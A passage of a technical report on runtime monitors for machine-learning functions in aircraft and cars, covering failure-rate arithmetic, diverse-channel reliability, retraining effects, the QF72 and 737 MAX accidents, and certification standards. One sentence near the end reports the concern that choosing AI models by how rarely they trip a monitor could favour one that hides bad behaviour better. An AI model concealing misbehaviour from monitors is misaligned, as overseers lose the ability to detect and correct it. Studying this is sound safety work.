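Lane detection passes this test in the system they used. If the obstacle detector fails and the lane estimate is correct, the obstacle fault is guaranteed not to cause a system failure, as under the earlier design. Each design has its own failure probability when both functions are wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault alone causes a failure, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle fault does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault disables the monitor.

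| Design | Chance of failure when both functions are wrong | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.91 |
| Monitor without lane data | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Monitor with lane data | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.505 |

With the invented values in the table, borrowing makes failure five times as likely when both functions are wrong, although Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and say that borrowing introduces no new failure modes. For example, the learned system might miss a stopped lorry and also place the lane boundary on the wrong side of it. The earlier monitor would stop the car, but the new one would only release the throttle.

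They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, because otherwise it may drift into oncoming traffic. This is reasonable for long-lasting faults, but a half-second lane error might cause no noticeable drift and still occur just when the monitor has to brake. The test for independence also allows the two functions to share a camera, so glare could make both wrong at once.

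The team made the learned system miss an obstacle and simulated each design ten times in each of two situations. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run with the learned system alone and stopped in every run with either monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no collisions, and the car completed the route in one of ten runs with the earlier monitor and seven of ten with the new one.

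When the monitor in the new design rejects a planned action, it can also send the obstacle's location to the learned system and request another plan. It then checks the new plan and stops the car if that fails too, so this link does not require trust in the learned system. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

All the obstacles were stationary, and the team assumed that the sensors worked and the lane estimates were correct. The simulations therefore show the benefit of borrowing the lane data but do not test the main risk, which is that the estimates are wrong. An airplane designer might similarly use a learned estimate of the runway's edge to decide whether a parked vehicle is in the airplane's path. The input manager's checks could reject an impossible value but not a plausible estimate that puts the edge in the wrong place.

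### When the monitor's own evidence is poor

A perception monitor sometimes lacks the information to check whether the network is right. For example, the satellite signal may be lost, the painted line may be worn away, and the inertial estimate may have been drifting for a minute. In a cautious design, the monitor intervenes in such cases, so the recovery function has to work without the missing information.

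This is easiest on the ground. An airplane can stop without knowing exactly where the centreline is, if the monitor acts while there is still enough room. But a stationary airplane may block a runway that others need, which is one reason Collins's system first tries slowing the airplane rather than stopping it.

Torens and colleagues suggest that an air taxi above a vertiport could hover and look again later, fly to another site, or ask a pilot for help. Hovering uses up the battery, so the monitor has to reserve enough energy for one of the other options.

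An airplane on a camera-guided approach can go around, which requires working engines and reliable measurements of airspeed, attitude and height, but not the position of the runway. Going around only postpones the problem, because the lens may be just as dirty on the next approach. The airplane eventually has to land by other means, perhaps at an airport with radio guidance. If no such airport is within range, no recovery function can complete the flight, and the operator should not allow the flight to depart.

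He and Schumann's system can also switch to a second network that performs less well overall but is less sensitive to dirt on the lens. The monitor selects this network when dirt appears where it would disturb the first one, which may keep the aircraft moving. However, the second network is still an unassured component, and the evidence that it copes with dirt comes from simulator runs. The design therefore also includes an assured fallback for when neither network is good enough.

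In the German design, the pilot is the fallback and always sees the camera image. A pilot on board can also look out of the window, but a remote pilot may have only the camera. If tape covered the lens, the remote pilot would receive the same blurred image as the network.

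## How much risk a monitor removes, and how it can add risk

The fourth premise of the argument for run-time assurance is that designers have assured the monitor and the recovery function, and that neither fails together with the complex function. This premise is false when a remote pilot backs up a neural network but sees only the same camera image, because a smeared lens makes both fail.

A monitor can miss a real danger and leave the complex function flying the aircraft towards an accident. It can also intervene when nothing is wrong. A false intervention adds a risk that would not exist without the monitor, because it switches control of a healthy aircraft to a recovery function that might fail.

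### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A complex function misbehaves dangerously once per 1,000 hours. The monitor misses one such case in 1,000, and it intervenes without need once per 100 hours. The recovery function fails once in 100,000 uses. If every missed danger and every failed recovery ends in an accident, the accident rate is

λm + λ(1 − m)r + φr.

Here λ is the rate of dangerous misbehaviour (10⁻³ per hour), m is the share of it that the monitor misses (10⁻³), φ is the rate of false interventions (10⁻² per hour) and r is the chance that a recovery fails (10⁻⁵). The table shows each term for monitors that differ only in m.

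| Monitor | Missed dangers per hour | Failed recoveries from real dangers | Failed recoveries after false interventions | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | none | none | 10⁻³ |
| Misses one danger in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Misses one danger in ten | 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Misses no dangers | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

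The monitor that misses one danger in 1,000 reduces the aircraft's risk by a factor of about 900. The remaining risk would meet the limit of about 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition, but it is still about 1,000 times too high for a catastrophic one.

A monitor may miss one danger in ten because the same conditions cause errors in both it and the complex function. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous misbehaviour happens in low sun, when glare affects both the network's camera and the monitor's. If the monitor misses those cases, it could catch 999 dangers out of 1,000 in all other light and still miss about a tenth overall, and tests flown only at midday would not reveal the problem.

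Even if the monitor missed no real danger, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour would remain, mostly from unnecessary interventions. Eliminating false alarms as well would still leave 10⁻⁸ per hour, because recovery sometimes fails after a real danger. To reach 10⁻⁹, the designer would need either a more reliable recovery function, or both fewer false alarms and a complex function that misbehaves less often.

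False interventions matter most when the complex function is already reliable. If the function misbehaved only once in 100 million hours, this monitor would remove almost all of that risk but add ten times as much through failed recoveries, so the aircraft would be safer without the monitor.

The example also shows a weakness in the claim that the argument works for any complex function. The accident rate depends on λ, which a designer who knows nothing about the complex function cannot estimate. The cautious choice is to assume that the function always misbehaves, but then the monitor and the recovery function have to achieve 10⁻⁹ per hour on their own. A designer who uses a weaker monitor needs evidence that the complex function rarely misbehaves.

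Estimating m is also hard. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor misses fewer than one danger in 1,000, testers would have to present it with about 3,000 dangers and see it catch them all. Those dangers would have to resemble the ones the complex function causes, and for a learned function nobody can list those in advance. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) gave the lack of such failure models as one reason monitors for machine learning are hard to specify. Records from service help only partly because, according to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report whether a constraint holds and don't measure how probable a failure is.

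### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 1,000 is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the complex function does. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why engineers usually cannot assume this, even when separate teams build the two channels (here, the complex function and its monitor) by different methods. Some situations are harder than others for any design, so when one channel fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

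Suppose that one situation in 100 is hard, and that each channel fails in a tenth of the hard situations and never in an easy one. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations. In a hard situation, both channels fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100, so they fail together in one of every 10,000 situations overall. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates, even though neither channel influences the other.

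In general, the chance that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the failure probabilities of the channels, and θ_A and θ_B express how likely each channel is to fail in a particular situation. The covariance, Cov, is large when the same situations are hard for both. Testers can estimate p_A and p_B by testing each channel alone, but they rarely know how difficulty varies across all the situations an aircraft may meet. Littlewood and Rushby do not conclude that diversity is useless. Experiments have shown considerable benefits on average, but that average does not give the figure for one particular pair of channels.

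The same problem arises when a single learned component processes several images of the same object. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a network that warns a taxiing crew of no-entry signs. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and it has 12 images of each sign. If one detection were enough and the misses were independent, a network that missed the sign in nearly half of the images would meet the target, because 0.49¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the camera takes all 12 images within a few seconds, so the same glare or dirt can spoil all of them.

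### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of pair. In the early 1990s, one of them had worked on assessing the two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The complex, computer-based system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor has to shut down. Nobody could plausibly claim that its software was free of faults, but such a claim was at least conceivable for the other system, which was simple and had no software.

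They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. The complex channel, A, fails with probability p_A on a random demand. For the simple channel, B, they do not use a failure rate. They use p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could cause a critical failure. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The pair fails only when both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
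2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. Knowing that B has a fault therefore reveals nothing about whether today's demand is a hard one for A.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the pair fails on a random demand with a probability of at most p_A × p_B.

The earlier example shows why it matters which probability goes into the formula. Channel B fails in some hard situations, so it is certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. The formula then gives a limit of one failure in 1,000, which is correct but includes no credit for B. A designer can claim credit only for a channel that is simple enough, and has been analysed thoroughly enough, that it probably has no critical faults.

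For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby adapt the formula to a monitor that watches a continuously operating function. The rate of missed dangers is at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B1,

where F_A is the failure rate of the monitored function, P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. With the invented complex function, which misbehaves once per 1,000 hours, and a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour plus M₁. This is the same figure as in the worked example, but it no longer requires the monitor's misses to be independent of the complex function's errors.

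### Assumptions behind the number

The multiplication holds for the true values of the two probabilities, but an assessor has only estimates, which may depend on each other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels, which gives a total of about C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates.

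They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C in a shutdown system, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, half of it from C. If better evidence reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think designers can avoid this limit from C in a monitored aircraft function, because a simple monitor has little in common with the function it watches apart from shared equipment. That equipment enters as M₁, which can be large. If a monitor and a network both depend on one satellite receiver, M₁ is at least as high as the rate at which the receiver misleads both of them.

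The value of P_B is the hardest to justify. Engineers can measure a failure rate by counting failures, but a given monitor either has a fault or does not, and a single failure disproves the claim that it is perfect. P_B therefore expresses an assessor's confidence in the specification, the proofs and the tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Ordinary aircraft certification doesn't supply a value, because its guidelines leave out failure probabilities for software by design, as Pai explains.

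A later proposal lets assessors state their confidence in each limit and then "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that P_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent sure that P_B is too, can be 85 per cent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. But 85 per cent confidence is a weak basis for a claim about catastrophic accidents. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. They confirmed that dependence between an assessor's beliefs remains a problem.

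For a learned function, F_A is easier to define than P_B. Pai points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its failure probability is therefore the share of inputs it gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in service. The same network has a different failure probability over snow than over fields, so opening a new route changes F_A even if the software stays the same.

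### False alarms and badly chosen limits

Littlewood and Rushby give the monitor one probability of being imperfect in detecting danger and another of being imperfect in avoiding false alarms. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a monitor that always raised an alarm would never miss a danger, but it would raise a false alarm whenever there was no danger.

A monitor has to meet a higher standard for false alarms than for missed dangers, because a false alarm can occur even when the complex function is working correctly. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that, for missed dangers, it is useful to show that the chance of the monitor being imperfect is one in 1,000. For false alarms, the designer may need to show a chance of one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

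A monitor that works perfectly can also raise a harmful alarm if its designers chose the wrong check. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that the system carrying the data had failed. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

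An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 had the opposite problem. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks. The one in charge calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms.

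They propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of how little is left. This would reveal a problem hours earlier and rarely give a false alarm. They see no comparable remedy for Flight 903 and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design there. How well a limit matches the danger varies by situation, so they treat this match as a matter of reliability, separate from whether the monitor is perfect. The match is often poor in learned perception, as the tests of image monitors on runway pictures showed.

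### How further training changes what a monitor catches

Developers retrain neural networks often, and ASTM presents easy upgrades of the complex function as a benefit of run-time assurance. If a monitor caught a fixed share of dangerous errors, every improvement to the network would make the aircraft safer in proportion. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this share, which they call coverage, stays the same.

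The researchers trained a network to drive a simulated car from camera images and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if the car was about to hit one. Each version drove 2,400 trips, covering 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash to see whether it would have prevented that crash.

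The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two best drivers without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
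| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18 per cent more often when each drove with the monitor. With the monitor, the fifth version also did worse than the second at the other traffic levels. A developer who had measured coverage on the second version and assumed the same coverage for the fifth would have predicted 39 per cent fewer crashes than happened.

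An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors in a given period, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Further training removes 80 of the errors that the monitor used to catch and introduces two new ones that it cannot. The network now makes only 22 dangerous errors, but 12 get past the monitor, up from 10. If training had only removed errors, no more than 10 would have got past the monitor, even if it caught a smaller percentage of those that remained.

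Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. Even at its best, their car crashed every few kilometres. They studied only one training run, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. The set-up also favoured the monitor, because unnecessary braking could not cause an accident. In dense traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in just under 1 per cent of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 13 seconds on average, and on a real road each could lead to a rear-end collision.

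They conclude that developers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change. This would remove much of the benefit of easy upgrades, but the conclusion does not apply equally to all monitors. If its model of the drone is right, a geofence monitor that allows for the worst command the network could give will catch every class of bad command, so retraining cannot shift the network's errors towards ones the monitor misses. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, such a monitor is possibly perfect, while one that prevents 76 per cent of crashes is certainly imperfect, so their formula gives no reduction in risk for it. Retraining the network may still increase the number of interventions, and with it the number of failed recoveries.

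Retraining a network is most likely to affect monitors that examine the network itself. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested such monitors at every tenth pass through the training data. Very small changes in the network that hardly affected its accuracy could significantly change how well the monitor detected unfamiliar inputs.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures the safety gained by a detector and its monitor together and compares it with the availability lost, the kind of joint assessment that Terrosi and colleagues call for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns AI systems in general, warns that developers who choose among versions of a model by how rarely they trigger the monitor could accidentally pick one that hides its bad behaviour better, though it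 describes the effect as probably minor in practice. By contrast, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a language model to make its written reasoning more informative improved the detection of unsafe answers on all three benchmarks. None of these papers repeats the driving experiment with a mature controller, so it remains unknown how often retraining makes a monitored vehicle less safe.

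### Qantas Flight 72: a filter that let bad data through

Investigators of two accidents found that protective functions had intervened because of false measurements. In both cases, conventional software, not machine learning, acted on a wrong value for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, and the right response is to lower the nose.

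On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three units for measuring airspeed, angle of attack and other flight data began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all its measurements, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down.

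FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost all occupants not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A weaker command followed nearly three minutes later. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured.

The aircraft had the information it needed to avoid this. The ATSB found in an interim report that the other two units were working correctly throughout, and that the flight-control computers filtered out some of the spikes but not all. For example, a filter might ignore a sudden jump, keep the last good value for one second, and then accept the sensor's next value. It would stop a single spike but let through another that arrived just as the one-second hold ended.

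Littlewood and Rushby blame a poor spike-rejection algorithm and note that the software had no diverse backup. Redundant computers downstream gave no protection because they would all act on the same false value. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was giving false readings (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). Authorities then grounded the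 whole fleet.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives explains that MCAS could do this repeatedly while the sensor's reading stayed too high. Each command might have been manageable alone, but together they could push the nose further and further down.

Boeing had counted on the crew to deal with a malfunction and assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what was happening. The investigators judged that this assumption, combined with the repeated activations, was wrong and inconsistent with classifying the hazard as "major". They did not attribute the accident to MCAS alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing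 factors in their report, including problems with maintenance and training.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome its command with the control column.

Requiring sensors to agree reduces false interventions but makes missed dangers more likely. Suppose each sensor wrongly reads too high once in 100,000 hours. With one sensor, MCAS activates falsely at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If two independent sensors both have to be wrong within the same hour, the rate falls to about 10⁻¹⁰. But a fault in either sensor now makes MCAS unavailable, which happens at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The trade-off is worthwhile if the aircraft rarely needs MCAS and the crew can fly without it. Requiring agreement helps much less if one cause, such as ice, affects both sensors.

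### What F3269 would have required

Both functions resemble the monitor and recovery function in F3269, with the pilot or autopilot as the complex function, although the standard did not apply to either aircraft. The table compares the provisions relevant to these accidents with what happened.

| Provision in the 2021 edition | Flight 72 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks on all data, even from assured sources (required) | The computers had a filter, but it let some spikes through | Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault |
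| Detection and handling of failures in the RTA components (required) | Applies to the faulty filter, if it belongs to the input manager | Applies if the designer counts the sensor logic as part of the input manager |
| Timing from sensor input to the end of the recovery (required) | Of little help, since the harm took under two seconds | Would have drawn attention to the three-second assumption |
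| Recovery function keeps its output within the predefined bounds (required) | A limit on sudden pitch commands in cruise could have reduced the injuries | A limit on total stabiliser movement could have stopped repeated commands from adding up |
| Acceptable false-alarm rate (recommended) | Would have prompted a study of false data | Would have prompted the same study |

The case for the standard is stronger with the 737 MAX than with Flight 72. A function that acts on one sensor without comparing its readings with anything else would have difficulty meeting ASTM's requirement for consistency checks. The designers of the system on Flight 72 had provided three units and a filter, so they could reasonably have claimed to meet it. The standard requires a check but does not establish that the check is good enough. ASTM's own example checks would accept a spike that stayed within the sensor's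 range.

ASTM advises designers to set the assurance level of the monitor and recovery function by the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause. For a function like MCAS, however, the worst hazard comes from the protection itself. A pilot who flies at too high an angle of attack may still recover, but a false and repeated nose-down command can destroy an aircraft that was flying normally. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft should cover such malfunctions, but a designer who considered only failures of the complex function could assign the monitor too low a level.

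## What certification authorities and standards accept

Advocates of run-time assurance argue that designers need not assure a monitored function to the level its hazard would otherwise require. This could mean that a neural network with a good monitor needs no assurance evidence, or only that it needs less than it would without one. ASTM F3269 can be read as allowing no evidence, but the aviation industry's general rules for aircraft development support only a reduction, and regulators have been even more cautious.

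In F3269, ASTM offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for an unassured or complex function. The monitor and the recovery function then need the assurance level that the hazard requires. This approach is easiest to justify when the monitor already allows for the worst command the network could give, as the drone's geofence monitor does. If that monitor's braking formula is correct and the sensors and brakes work as expected, better records of how the network was trained would not make the drone less likely to cross the geofence. A developer with a fixed budget would protect people on the ground better by spending it on the monitor than on those records.

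The network still affects the risk through how often it triggers the recovery function. Suppose that a recovery fails once in 100,000 uses and that the monitor misses nothing. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the network may trigger a recovery no more than once in 10,000 hours, and someone needs evidence that it stays within that limit. If an operator can accept one crash in 100,000 hours, as might be reasonable for a small drone over empty fields, the network could trigger a recovery every hour. ASTM's position is therefore much easier to defend for the drone than for an airliner.

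### How far an architecture can lower an assurance level

ARP4754, the industry guidance on developing aircraft and their systems, gave designers a way to lower assurance levels long before F3269. If a network steers an airliner along the runway and a monitor can hand the steering to a conventional controller, an accident happens only if the network goes wrong and the monitor or the controller also fails. ARP4754 calls such a combination a functional failure set and each contributor a member. If the members are independent, the designer may give some of them a lower assurance level than the hazard would require of a single function.

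The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, gives two options for each of the two most severe classes of failure.

| Worst effect of the combined failure | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One member at level A, the others at C or higher | Two members at level B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | One member at level B, the others at D or higher | Two members at level C, any others at D or higher |

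The levels for the "others" are minimums. If a member's own errors could do serious harm while everything else worked, the designer has to assign the level that matches that harm. Two members that implement the same mistaken requirement do not count as independent, even if separate teams wrote the code.

These options do not allow a member with no assurance when the combined failure would be catastrophic. The lowest combination they allow is a monitor at level A and a network at level C, the pairing Fenn and colleagues described for a learned component. Applicants now work from the successor edition, ARP4754B, so they must confirm the minimums there. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations on parts of that edition that needed explanation, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

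The minimum of level C is a problem for neural networks, because Dmitriev and colleagues could meet the conventional software objectives only at level D. For a hazardous function, a designer could in principle put a level B monitor around a level D network and use existing methods for both. For a catastrophic function, the monitor lowers the network's level from A to C, where conventional methods still don't work.

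A minimum assurance level for the network is justified because the monitor may have a fault, or its limits may match the hazard poorly. In either case, the network's own error rate determines how often someone is in danger. But an assurance level describes how rigorously developers worked and doesn't provide a failure rate, so a designer can't use the assurance levels of a level C network and a level A monitor to calculate their combined risk.

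### EASA and the assurance of learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts with the neural network, for which it asks applicants to provide learning assurance. This is evidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and handles new inputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what this involves. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to comply.

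For a network that finds runways in camera images, the work might go as follows:

1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate, and collect images that cover them, including low sun, wet tarmac and worn paint. Check that the labels are right and that no important condition is missing.
2. Train the network, and record the data, settings and software, so that an engineer can later trace how a particular version came about.
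3. Test it on separate images and put a figure on how much worse it may perform on new images than on familiar ones. EASA calls this a generalisation bound.
4. Disturb the images with noise and other small changes, and measure how much the answers move.
5. Load the network onto the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves like the version that passed the tests. A smaller computer may store each weight with fewer digits, for example, which can change some answers.

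This approach makes most sense for perception. The German Aerospace Center's people detector missed 13 per cent of the objects even in the conditions it was designed for, and only better data, better training or a more realistic estimate of the error rate could have addressed those misses.

EASA's concept paper for machine learning, Issue 2, includes safety risk mitigation as one of its four building blocks. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects additional safety measures to address the remaining risk when a model's internal logic can't be fully understood. They also list run-time monitors among the methods being studied as possible means of compliance. The applicant therefore assures the learning first and then adds protection against the remaining risk, whereas a designer who uses F3269 as an alternative to design-time assurance starts with the protection. EASA's paper covers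 learning assurance in more detail, giving it 38 of 283 pages, compared with about two for safety risk mitigation.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains nothing at level A or B, and only models that developers train beforehand on labelled examples. It does not allow a lower level just because the learned component is part of a larger system.

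That last rule matters a great deal to run-time assurance, but it can be read in two ways. It may only forbid a developer to split a learned component into parts, such as two networks that vote, and claim a lower level for each. A conventional monitor outside the component could then still lower the component's level, as under ARP4754A. Or the rule may forbid any credit for the surrounding architecture, in which case a monitored network in a catastrophic function would stay at level A, which EASA does not yet accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the component must have "the full rigor of its assigned level", which is consistent with both readings because the designer assigns the level after considering the architecture.

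EASA accepts reasoning similar to run-time assurance for AI tools used on the ground. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that such a tool may not need qualification (formal approval) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For instance, a maintenance organisation could use an unproven program to find cracks in X-ray images if an inspector also examined every image. The inspector can take an hour over one image, but a monitor in flight has only a fraction of a second. The monitor also usually checks only that the aircraft stays within certain limits, rather than verifying the whole output.

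### From concept paper to European rules

The concept paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance, though EASA may apply the objectives to individual certification projects. EASA is preparing binding rules because the EU's AI Act requires it to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. Its rulemaking plan is based on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so the rules are likely to keep the paper's emphasis on learning assurance.

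EASA is developing its AI proposals in two stages. The first, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed framework classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, then adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety. The framework includes risk mitigation alongside technical robustness and explainability, which gives no obvious support for using a monitor as a replacement for robustness and explainability.

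A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations, which contain the detailed rules on aircraft systems. An applicant who wants to certify a monitored autopilot therefore needs this proposal most. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026. In September 2026, EASA's list of its recent work included the first proposal but not the second.

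EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned controllers, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Many current designs rely on a person for recovery and lose that function if the person is removed. In the German tests of a people detector, for example, the pilot was the fallback.

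### The joint industry standard

EASA and the FAA can both accept a software standard like DO-178C because an international committee wrote it. A similar committee is preparing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee has members from EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics in Europe, and from SAE, which is responsible for ARP4754.

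The standard's first version will cover only frozen models, which no longer learn in service, trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with the right answers attached. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, explains that developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the document if the assessment results in a level above C. The committee presents this limit and the ban on learning in service as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. It does not include run-time monitors in its list of safeguards.

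The level C limit may still suit run-time assurance, because ED-324 is meant to supply methods that work for a network at level C, the lowest level ARP4754A allows in a catastrophic function. DO-178C and ED-324 could then cover both parts of the design, with the monitor developed to level A under the first and the network to level C under the second. This depends on authorities agreeing that the monitor justifies the lower level for the network, and EASA's rule is ambiguous on that point.

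The new standard also leaves the safety monitor out of its central unit, the machine learning constituent. The committee defines this constituent as one or more models plus the data processing required to run them, and treats it as a single unit for assurance. The monitor falls outside the definition because it isn't required to run the model. Designers who keep to this definition avoid the mistake that Fenn and colleagues warned about, in which a network and its monitor form one unit and share one assurance level.

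Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about whether the draft will be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the trained network that flies. In meetings with industry, the FAA has named properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then measure, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in an output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

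These measurements would also help the designer of a monitor. For example, the designer could use an expected error and a confidence level for the network's position estimate to predict how often the aircraft will reach the trigger threshold. Even a perfect record of the training process would not provide that information.

Publication is behind schedule. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page, which tracks the committee's work, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supplement on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

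### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. When existing guidance does not cover an applicant's proposal, the FAA and the applicant can agree on a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that a design meets the regulations. They record it in an issue paper, which applies to that project.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a low-risk function. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company described the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance on that basis.

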